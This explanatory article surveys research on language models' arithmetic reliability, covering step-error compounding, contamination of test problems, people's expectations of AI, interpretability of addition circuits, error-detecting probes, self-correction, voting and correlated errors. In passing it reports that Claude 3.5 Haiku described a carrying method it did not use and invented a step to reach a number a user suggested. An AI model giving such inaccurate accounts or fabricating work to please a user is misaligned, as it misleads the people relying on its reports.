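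The values in the table above are similar to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro reversing a list. Multiplication was much noisier. With the fitted parameters, Flash's accuracy falls to 50 percent when the second factor has about 8 digits, and Pro's does when it has about 12.

The prompt made a large difference here too. In one version, the researchers told Flash to label every digit with its place by writing each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. The model then multiplied the two polynomials and converted the result back into a number. With this prompt, Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary one. Based on the fitted parameters, Flash's 50 percent point was about 17 digits.

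The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. The researchers suspect that Pro uses different methods for different lengths, which would mean that no single noise rate could describe it. When they made it follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its results fit the formula. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the prompt also changed in other ways. The formula also overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists.

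Even a close fit is weak evidence that errors arise in the way Raju and Netrapalli describe, because a second version of the formula fitted the data equally well. In that version, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length, as it would if the disturbances were unrelated to one another. The researchers prefer the first version because it usually gives small values of q, which are easier to interpret as a number of likely wrong tokens. But even in the first version, q ranged from 0.24 to 13.9, and a value like 0.24 is hard to interpret as a number of tokens.

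A tester can use the formula without accepting the explanation. By measuring accuracy at several lengths and fitting a curve, the tester can estimate accuracy at the lengths in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro's additions show that these estimates can be wrong if the tester doesn't check that the curve fits the model and prompt, or extends it beyond the tested lengths.

### Errors over many steps

Most practical calculations consist of many small steps, so even a low error rate per step adds up. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself, then all t steps are right with probability pᵗ. Under these assumptions, a model that gets 99.9 percent of steps right completes 500 steps without an error only 61 percent of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

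Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a given probability s:

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that is 99 percent accurate per step has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point lets the model handle a task about ten times longer, yet the two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

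The length of a calculation also affects how many test problems are needed. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 single steps without an error show only that at least 99.9 percent are right, so up to 39 percent of 500-step calculations could still fail. To show that 99 percent of those calculations would succeed, a tester would need about 150,000 correct steps in a row.

The formula is only a first approximation, because accuracy per step does not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn of a conversation, the model received one of the words and had to add its value to a running total. Most of the models did this almost perfectly in the first turn. But without written working, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

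The researchers suspected that a model is more likely to make a mistake if the conversation already contains mistakes. To test this, they replaced the model's earlier totals with a set in which a chosen proportion were wrong, and measured its accuracy in turn 100. The more wrong totals there were, the less accurately the model updated the latest one. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, even when all the earlier totals were wrong.

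Sinha and colleagues also measured how many values a model could add in a single turn while giving the right total at least 80 percent of the time. Without written steps, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters managed no more than six. Models that wrote out their reasoning did far better:

| Model | Values added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
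| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. Even at that low rate, up to one in five totals would be wrong at this length. These models are from 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer calculations.

### Fresh and reworded problems

A test measures calculation only if the model hasn't memorised the answers. Many published problems are on the internet and can end up in training data. One example is GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 school word problems that researchers have used since 2021. Testers can check for memorised answers by changing the names and numbers in such problems.

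In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and created 50 new versions of each. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and the researchers saw this as a sign that models cannot truly reason.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They argue that the 5,000 new problems are not 5,000 independent trials, because a model that fails one version of a problem is likely to fail others. A standard formula for this situation gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. For n answers in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between answers in the same group, it is

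n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ were 0.5, the 5,000 answers would provide only as much information as about 196 independent ones. Długosz and colleagues accounted for the grouping by allowing each of the 100 problems to have its own difficulty.

They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, although the original study described the ranges as close to those in GSM8K. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When the models wrote Python code for ordinary software to run, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. Some of the original decline was therefore probably due to calculation errors rather than unfamiliar wording.

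The format of the answer also mattered. Llama 3 8B did much worse when the worked examples in the prompt had a different layout, and often gave no answer. A tester who counts every empty reply as a wrong calculation would underestimate how well this model calculates.

The new analysis doesn't rule out an effect on the other 12 models, because a drop of a few percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance with only 100 original problems. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

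Changing the numbers also gives less protection once the templates are public, because a developer could train a model on them, and it would then recognise the problems whatever numbers they contained. *LPDS* (2026), a later test of robustness, reuses the same 100 templates with longer lists of names and objects.

Srivastava and colleagues use software that generates new problems from random numbers and calculates the answers, instead of using a fixed set of problems. For arithmetic, it creates lists of 8 to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a particular one before.

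This prevents a model from memorising answers, but it can still be trained on the same kinds of problems. When the researchers trained five models on 66,000 of their problems and tested them on new ones, scores rose by 27 to 38 percent on the easy and medium tasks and by 10 to 15 percent on the hard ones. They regard such gains as real learning, but a model trained on one format may do less well when the same sum appears in an email or a spreadsheet.

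Random sums test only calculation, so a tester who wants to find set-up errors needs word problems, preferably new ones based on the questions that users ask. Even generated problems should stay private until the test is over. Srivastava and colleagues used the same starting value, 42, for the random numbers in all their main tests and published the software, so anyone can recreate those problems and train a model on them. Later testers can avoid this by using a new, secret starting value.

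## Does an unfamiliar method make an answer less trustworthy?

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit, which is not how schools teach addition. One view is that people should trust its sums less because of this, since they judge calculations by assumptions that hold for people but may not hold for a model. Another view is that only its record of right and wrong answers matters, since most people trust pocket calculators without knowing how they work. Knowing the method could also raise trust by showing where errors occur.

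The evidence mostly suggests that an unfamiliar method removes the usual reasons for trusting a model on untested cases, but is not evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

### What people infer from one answer

Someone who sees a colleague solve a hard problem can reasonably expect the same colleague to solve an easier one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make the same inference about AI, and call this human projection. If a task has difficulty D for people and d for the AI, a person perceives its difficulty for the AI as

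λD + (1 − λ)d,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the projection. Suppose that 80 percent of people fail a problem and the AI fails it 20 percent of the time. A person with λ = 0.5 would expect the AI to fail half the time.

To test this, the researchers gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people recruited online. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a problem was almost useless for predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it. But the 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

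Projection can lead people to use a model for the wrong tasks. In another experiment, participants repeatedly assigned problems to either a person or ChatGPT and saw whether the answer was right. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while ChatGPT solved 66 percent of each. It was therefore best to give people the easy problems and ChatGPT the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 55 percent of participants settled on this division and 34 percent gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented it as a black box, those figures were 73 and 15 percent. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, but the result suggests people can learn to stop projecting.

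Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, explain how projection can make a more capable model give worse results in use. For example, one model might do arithmetic without mistakes and nothing else, while a second does arithmetic equally well and can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who assumes it can do all calculus will get wrong answers from it, while someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic will not.

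To measure such expectations, they asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these responses, covering 79 kinds of task, and used them to train a small language model to predict people's expectations. They then compared its predictions with the real answers of eight models, scoring each prediction as

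yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Here b is the expected probability of a correct answer, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The weight α is larger for users who have more to lose from a wrong answer. A user with weight α uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent for α = 1 and 99 percent for α = 99.

At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight, with an average score of 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 99 percent it came last with 0.379, although the best model scored only 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a few good answers from a large model can make people overconfident in it. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B answer an economics question about income and saving became more confident that it could work out

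((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)),

which is −3. The model got it wrong.

Strange mistakes can also make people trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. Some of the useless answers were on the right subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were on a different subject, such as baby food. Parents rated the two kinds equally useless, but 49 percent of those who saw the first kind then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the second.

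The evidence is mixed. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted that mistakes on easy tasks would put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. In its experiment, 577 people used a diagram-drawing AI tool that made errors at a set rate. They used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not have a significantly larger effect. People may project less when they can see a tool's results on a narrow task, though the study didn't test this explanation.

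### Whether the inferences hold

Difficulty for people predicts difficulty for AI on some tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested five models on long tasks that involve operating a computer. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3 percent were hard for the models. But of those that would take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1 percent were easy for the models and 44.4 percent were hard. At least in this test, a task being hard for people is a reasonable warning that models will struggle, but you can't infer much from it being easy. These tasks depend heavily on reading a screen, so the figures don't transfer to arithmetic.

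Models generally find longer sums harder, as people would expect, but Bie and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on certain longer sums than on shorter ones. This is also evidence against the idea that models build long additions out of simple steps, because more steps should then mean more errors. They describe the models' behaviour as "neither strictly human-like nor purely compositional".

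A third assumption is that someone who describes a method has used it. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 shows that this assumption can also be wrong.

Bie and colleagues conclude that current models have not found reliable ways to add and have serious weaknesses that nobody can fully anticipate. They write that tools or special training could probably fix addition, but that fixing weaknesses one at a time as people discover them is not a promising route to a reliable general-purpose system. This is a strong argument against assuming that a model can add because it can prove theorems. But the argument is about unreliability and its evidence is wrong answers, so it would not apply to an unfamiliar method that never failed.

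### The pocket calculator

Bie and colleagues note that even large models do worse than a simple calculator, especially beyond 50 digits. Few people who use a calculator could explain how it finds a square root, but this doesn't seem to make its answers less trustworthy. If a good record is enough reason to trust a calculator, it could be enough for a model too.

A calculator's users don't need to know its method, but they depend on the manufacturer knowing it. Engineers start from a specification of what numbers the device accepts, how many digits it displays and how it rounds. They design circuits to meet the specification and test them against it. In a simple adding circuit, every column has the same parts and passes its carry to the next. Engineers can therefore check every case for one column, check the connections, and conclude that the circuit will also correctly add numbers that nobody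 has tried.

A model's direct answer has no such backing, because no developer has specified which calculations the model will get right when it answers directly, and nobody understands its method well enough to infer this from a few tests. GPT-5.2, for example, correctly multiplied numbers up to 126 but got 127 × 82 wrong.

Ordinary hardware can be wrong as well. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor made mistakes in some divisions. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, it gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because five entries were missing from its division table. Engineers knew the method, so they could work out which divisions were at risk and correct the table in later chips. GPT-5.2's wrong product doesn't reveal a specific fault like this that OpenAI could correct.

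A model's test record is still enough if a tester has tried every case with the same prompt and settings. It is also enough if the tested problems were a random sample of the work the model will actually do. The 3/n limit on the error rate after an error-free sample holds whether the model uses columns, waves or a method nobody has thought of.

Knowing the general type of method a model uses may also reveal little about its accuracy. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B both represented numbers as a helix, but GPT-J made about ten times as many mistakes. Someone who knows Llama's score and then learns about the helix has no reason to expect more errors on the same sums.

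The method matters when the model is given a new kind of problem, such as an invoice with forty lines. A child who reliably adds two columns of digits can probably add six, because the procedure repeats. We can't conclude the same from Llama's high score on small sums, because nobody has shown that its method repeats. A tester would have to try longer sums or find out how the model does them.

### People also estimate

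Haiku's method may not be so unfamiliar, because people also combine rough estimates with memorised facts. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, author of *The Number Sense*, argues that people have an approximate sense of quantity that is partly separate from exact calculation. In 1991, he and Laurent Cohen described a patient with brain damage who accepted 2 + 2 = 5 but easily rejected 2 + 2 = 9. The patient could no longer add exactly but still had a sense of roughly how large the answer should be.

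A 1999 study by Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues found a similar separation in healthy people. They taught Russian–English bilinguals new sums in one of their two languages. The participants were then slower to give exact answers in the other language, but no slower to choose the closest approximate answer. Exact sums, unlike estimates, seem to depend partly on the language in which people learn them.

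This resembles Haiku's two paths only in outline, and it isn't evidence that brains and language models add in the same way. When someone adds 36 and 59 in columns, the columns give every digit of the answer, so an estimate is a separate check. If they forget to carry and write 85, they may notice that 36 + 60 is already 96. Haiku uses its estimate to produce the answer, so nothing in the two paths could reveal that the estimate was wrong by ten.

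A person who is unsure of a mental sum can also switch to pen and paper, and usually knows whether they calculated or guessed. A model that has to answer at once can't start writing out columns halfway through a forward pass. It has no exact procedure to fall back on and no separate estimate to check against, and this sets it apart from a person more than the fact that it estimates.

### Small models with a known method

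People can place a good deal of trust in an unfamiliar method if researchers work out how it works. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained very small transformers to do addition. Their "known-good" standard requires that researchers understand the model's algorithm and the parts that carry it out, that they have identified and tested every kind of unusual case, and that the model make at most one mistake in a million.

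An earlier one-layer model for five-digit sums was about 99 percent accurate. It could pass a carry across two columns but failed when the carry had to travel further, as in 77,778 + 22,222 = 100,000. Quirke and colleagues added a second layer. They found that the new model sorts the columns into three groups before it writes the first digit:

- a column that adds up to 10 or more definitely produces a carry;
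- a column that adds up to 9 produces one only if it receives one;
- a column that adds up to 8 or less never produces one.

In 44,444 + 55,556, the units add up to 10 and every other column adds up to 9. The definite carry from the units therefore makes each of the other columns carry in turn, so the answer starts with a 1. Schools don't teach addition this way, but the method is exact for numbers of the length the model handles.

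Someone who understands the method also knows which cases to test. A carry travels from the units through all the other columns in only about one in 22,000 random five-digit sums. A test of 3,000 random sums has roughly a one in eight chance of including at least one such sum, so a model that always failed on them would usually pass. Quirke and colleagues made these cases more common in training and wrote tests for them by hand.

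To confirm the method, the researchers replaced the output of each part of the model with its average and observed which answers went wrong. Their first two theories of the algorithm failed such tests. The third passed, and they found the same algorithm in seven other models, which added numbers of 5, 6 or 10 digits. "Verified" here means supported by experiments, not proved. With ten billion possible five-digit sums, an error rate of one in a million would still allow 10,000 wrong answers.

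The approach was harder to apply when the models had a second task. Quirke and colleagues copied a verified addition model into larger models and trained these to subtract as well. The new models were at least 99.999 percent accurate and reused much of the addition model, but many of the copied parts were now used for subtraction too. When the researchers tried to keep the copied parts unchanged during training, accuracy fell. They didn't call the new models known-good because they didn't fully understand the combined algorithm.

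Commercial language models are much further from that standard. Quirke's models handled only sums in a fixed layout, written with 14 symbols. A chatbot has to recognise a sum in an email or a table, and the parts it uses for addition may also help it predict the year of a journal volume. Quirke and colleagues leave the use of verified parts in large models to future work.

### How well researchers understand large models

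Anthropic's interpretability team, which traced Haiku's addition, long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that this had proved difficult and that the team now concentrated on work that could help AI safety within about 18 months. The update also says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More of the calculation may therefore be missing from the written reasoning and detectable only through interpretability research.

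Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that attempts at near-complete understanding were useless in one of the team's case studies. A simple comparison of a model's activity on two prompts worked instead.

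Researchers at Goodfire are more optimistic. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finds that neurons matter for few inputs, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that their activity is predictable.

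If this is right, it removes a major obstacle, but describing the neurons isn't enough to give an error rate. Nikankin and colleagues had already matched most of the important arithmetic neurons in one Llama model to simple rules. Errors depend on how hundreds of such rules combine in a particular calculation.

A plausible account of a method may also be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistics appeared to find brain activity related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that common methods for explaining AI models, including probes, can likewise produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against specific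 alternatives. Without such tests, a false account of how a model adds could make people trust its sums more for no good reason.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to go further and use the structure a model has learned to calculate how often it will fail. Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that this could reveal rare failures that have never appeared in any test. The method is still a plan, intended for estimating the risk of catastrophic behaviour. For arithmetic, it would estimate a model's error rate on forty-line invoices without running the model on thousands of them.

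Partial knowledge already helps testers choose tests. Someone who knows that many models have trouble with columns that add up to 9 can include more of those columns, as Quirke and colleagues did. But these tests cover only the weaknesses researchers have found so far, so a tester still needs a random sample of real work to estimate how often the model fails.

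## Can models find errors in their own or others' calculations?

The easiest way to check a number from a chatbot is to ask the chatbot whether it is right. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in four small models, being able to do a sum did not mean the model could tell when someone else had done it wrong.

### Judging a sum without working it out

The four models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers gave them short solutions, such as "Jane has 5 + 8 = 13 apples. So, Jane has 13 apples in total", and asked whether the reasoning was valid. To create errors, they changed either one of the two 13s, for example to 16, or both to the same wrong number, which left the solution wrong but consistent. They paired each wrong solution with a correct version, and a model scored only if it judged both correctly.

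| Model | Only the sum wrong | Sum and final answer both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The models missed errors in these sums, even though all four got every sum right when they had to complete them themselves.

The explanation is that the models compare the two stated numbers before they have finished calculating the sum. Attention in each layer consists of many separate units called heads. Bertolazzi and colleagues found "consistency heads", mainly in the lower and middle layers, that respond when the digits of the two stated numbers match. Nothing at this stage compares those numbers with the true sum. The network calculates the sum mostly in higher layers, and probes could read the correct result reliably only there.

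To test this, the researchers fed the result back into an earlier layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they added the activity from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the solutions with two matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the others. Two of the other models also improved a lot, but Llama improved only modestly.

A user can't move activity between layers, but asking the model to write out the sum again before judging it might have a similar effect, because every layer can use a result already in the text. The study didn't test this. It covered only sums of two single digits, in models from 2024, so larger models may not have the same gap.

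### Reading errors from internal activity

If the network contains the correct result, a probe might detect an error that the model itself would miss. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this on three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B. They trained one probe to read the first digit the model was about to write, and another to read the first digit of the correct answer. In the last layers, both were right more than 90 percent of the time. When they disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most of the researchers' error detectors, some based on this principle and one trained directly to spot mistakes, were more than 90 percent accurate.

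The second probe doesn't seem to have simply learned to add. Other probes could already read the digits of both numbers in layer 5, with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, so a probe that could add should have found the correct answer there. Instead, the answer became readable only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues think the model holds partial, noisy information about the right answer and doesn't make full use of it.

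Without further training, the detectors also correctly judged about 85 percent of the steps in the model's solutions to school word problems that need only addition. The model wrote each of these steps as an equation in a fixed format.

These percentages come from tests in which roughly half the model's answers were wrong. Suppose instead that a model makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 calculations, and that a detector is right 90 percent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. The detector would catch 9 of the mistakes but also flag 99 correct answers, so only about one warning in twelve would point to a real mistake.

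Finding an error was also much easier than getting the model to fix it. The detector flagged 200 of 685 steps from the word problems, and 178 of the flagged steps were wrong. After each flagged step, the researchers added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo it. The best wordings repaired 11.8 percent of the 178 wrong steps. Most wordings left all 22 correct flagged steps unchanged.

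### Overwriting a wrong digit

Wen and colleagues tried a more direct repair, which changes the digit without asking the model. It builds on their noisy quantisation model, which traces errors to a noisy estimate of the carry potential. One probe reads r, the last digit of the column's own sum, and another reads the carry potential Φ. The digit to write should then be

(r + ⌊Φ⌋) mod 10.

The reading of Φ is imprecise, so the method allows a tolerance, such as 0.1. Suppose the probes read r = 4 and Φ = 1.50. The carry must be 1, so the digit should be 5, and if the model writes 6, the software changes it to 5. If the probes read Φ = 1.96 with the same r, the carry could be 1 or 2, and the software accepts either 5 or 6.

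The researchers compared this with two alternatives, again on sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B. One has the model redo a digit whenever a probe's output disagrees with it, as Sun and colleagues did. The other replaces the model's digit with the one a probe predicts.

| Method | Digits correct | Wrong digits repaired | Correct digits kept | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.26% | – | – | 28.1% |
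| Asking again | 79.90% | 0.08% | 99.98% | 26.1% |
| Replacing with a probe's digit | 89.13% | 31.73% | 97.65% | 30.0% |
| Checking r and Φ, no tolerance | 87.27% | 44.39% | 94.07% | 23.2% |
| Checking r and Φ, tolerance 0.1 | 89.56% | 30.46% | 98.13% | 32.4% |

The paper calls the third column "true positive correction", which is a share of all the digits that were originally wrong, and the fourth "false positive preservation", which is a share of all the digits that were originally correct. Sun and colleagues use the same names but count only flagged steps, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable.

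The row for asking again can't be right. It shows accuracy falling by more than six percentage points, which could not have happened if 99.98 percent of the correct digits had survived. The figures for two other models are consistent. Asking again corrected 17.6 percent of the wrong digits in Gemma 3 4B and 8.4 percent in Qwen3-8B, but it also made 8.7 and 6.2 percent of the correct digits wrong. Accuracy fell in both models because they had more correct digits than wrong ones. The claim that asking again corrects almost nothing therefore rests on one doubtful row, but reported accuracy fell in all three models.

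Checking r and Φ also leaves too many errors to be a practical fix. About two thirds of Qwen3-4B's answers still contained a wrong digit, and in Qwen3-8B the simple replacement got 64.4 percent of whole answers right, against 57.1 percent for checking r and Φ. Wen and colleagues present the method mainly as a test of their theory. When they gave it the true carry instead of the probe's estimate, without any tolerance, 96.0 percent of digits were correct, compared with 90.5 percent when they gave it the true column sum instead. This supports their view that the carry is the weak point.

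All these methods need access to the model's internal activity. The company operating a commercial model has this access, as does anyone running an open model on their own hardware, but people who use a chatbot or pay for a model's output over the internet normally receive only text. Even those with access have little reason to use a probe on a plain sum, because the ordinary software that supplied the right answers for training the probe could do the sum itself. Probes might be more useful for calculations within prose, but Sun and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that they work there.

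### Asking again

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) traces research on models correcting their own answers back to Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its answer. Early results looked good, but Sun and colleagues cite a later analysis by Huang and colleagues, according to which some of the reported gains came from using the correct answers to guide the corrections. A user who needs to check a calculation doesn't have the correct answer, so the model must find the error by itself. According to research that Bertolazzi and colleagues summarise, models are better at correcting an error that someone has pointed out than at finding one.

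Models also seem to be worse at correcting their own errors than errors in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted errors in either the user's message or the model's own earlier output and compared how often the model corrected them. Tsui calls the gap between the two the self-correction blind spot, and puts it at 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The models were apparently able to correct these errors but didn't. They rarely followed their own errors with words that introduce a correction, such as "But" or "However", and adding such a word to their output made them correct more errors.

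This suggests pasting a calculation into a new conversation as someone else's work, rather than asking "Are you sure?" in the old one. The new request shouldn't mention a suspected answer, because Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a step to reach a number the user had suggested. Sinha and colleagues' results with running totals suggest that models that reason before they answer may need these precautions less.

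### Majority voting

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then at least two out of three are wrong with probability

V(e) = 3e²(1 − e) + e³.

If each of three answers has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is 2.8 percent. A majority vote fails less often than that, because two wrong answers may differ from each other.

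Some errors aren't random, though. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, more votes only confirm it. Let s be the share of such questions, and q the error rate on all the others. The error rate after a vote is then

s + (1 − s)V(q),

which can never be less than s. The table compares three models that each get 10 percent of questions wrong when asked once. It treats all wrong answers to a question as identical, and V changes with the number of answers.

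| Answers per question | All errors random | Half the errors repeat every time | All errors repeat every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 25 | practically 0 | 5.0% | 10% |

Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 60 percent of the time, that answer wins a majority in 68 percent of five-sample votes.

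When a model answers without writing out its working, it is particularly likely to repeat an error, because only the random draw of tokens differs between attempts. If the answer is a single token, taking the most common answer from many attempts finds the token with the highest score, which the software could have picked without a vote. Voting can then correct an unlucky draw, but not a miscalculation. It can help more when the model writes out its working, because different attempts can take different routes to the answer.

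*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how far a model's agreement with itself can be trusted. It used 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 answers to one question in each run. In 77 percent of the largest model's runs on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least 80 percent of the answers were the same. The shared answer was wrong in 48 percent of those runs.

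Agreement predicted correctness somewhat better on competition mathematics, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its rank correlation with correctness was between 0.31 and 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions. One likely reason is that random mistakes rarely coincide when there are a thousand possible answers instead of four. Agreement on a long number should therefore be stronger evidence of correctness than agreement on a multiple-choice option, though it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

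### Errors that different models share

Polling different models would catch errors if the models failed on different questions. Software engineers had hoped that separately written programs would likewise fail on different inputs, and in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two universities had separately written 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

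Language models have even more in common, since companies train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third of the time expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

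A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting doesn't reveal which one.

Those studies used multiple-choice questions, which make it easy for models to pick the same wrong answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) also tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems without answer options. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. No vote or other way of choosing among their answers could have got these right. Chen's best estimates from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 percent, so testing models in pairs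 can underestimate how often all the models in a large panel are wrong together. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

None of these studies measured shared errors in plain arithmetic, where models may differ more. A model prone to close carry errors and one prone to misalignment would often give different wrong sums, so the user could tell that at least one was wrong. But many models make close carry errors, so two models could also make the same error.

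### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer model judges an answer instead of producing its own. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both accept a false statement. If they accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

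Suppose one reviewer misses 10 percent of wrong totals and another misses 5 percent. If their errors are independent, only 0.5 percent of wrong totals get past both. If the first reviewer also misses every wrong total that the second misses, 5 percent get past both, so using both catches no more than using the second alone.

People often recommend choosing a reviewer from a different company or model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using probes to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another type of probe, it was slightly higher, at 8.9 percent compared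 with 8.4 percent.

The formula shows why the benefit is small. In the example where the reviewers miss 10 and 5 percent of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 2.9 to 2.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing the better reviewer with one that misses 2 percent reduces that share to 1.7 percent. An accurate reviewer from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another.

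Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A user asks a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both answers are yes, one must be wrong. However, the check misses the error when both answers are wrong, because they are still consistent with each other.

Shared errors also distort tests that use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. They also sometimes reject correct answers from more accurate models, and so underrate them. A developer who lets a stronger model grade a weaker one's calculations without recomputing them may therefore underestimate the error rate.

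### Errors planted in financial statements

Reviewers can also fail by objecting to correct numbers. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested this with the annual accounts of 43 large American companies. Each set contained a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement. Panda planted errors by changing a single number in a set, usually by 0.5 to 20 percent, so that it no longer agreed with the rest. Fourteen models were given a prompt that listed common relationships to check, and reviewed 43 correct sets and 62 with a planted error.

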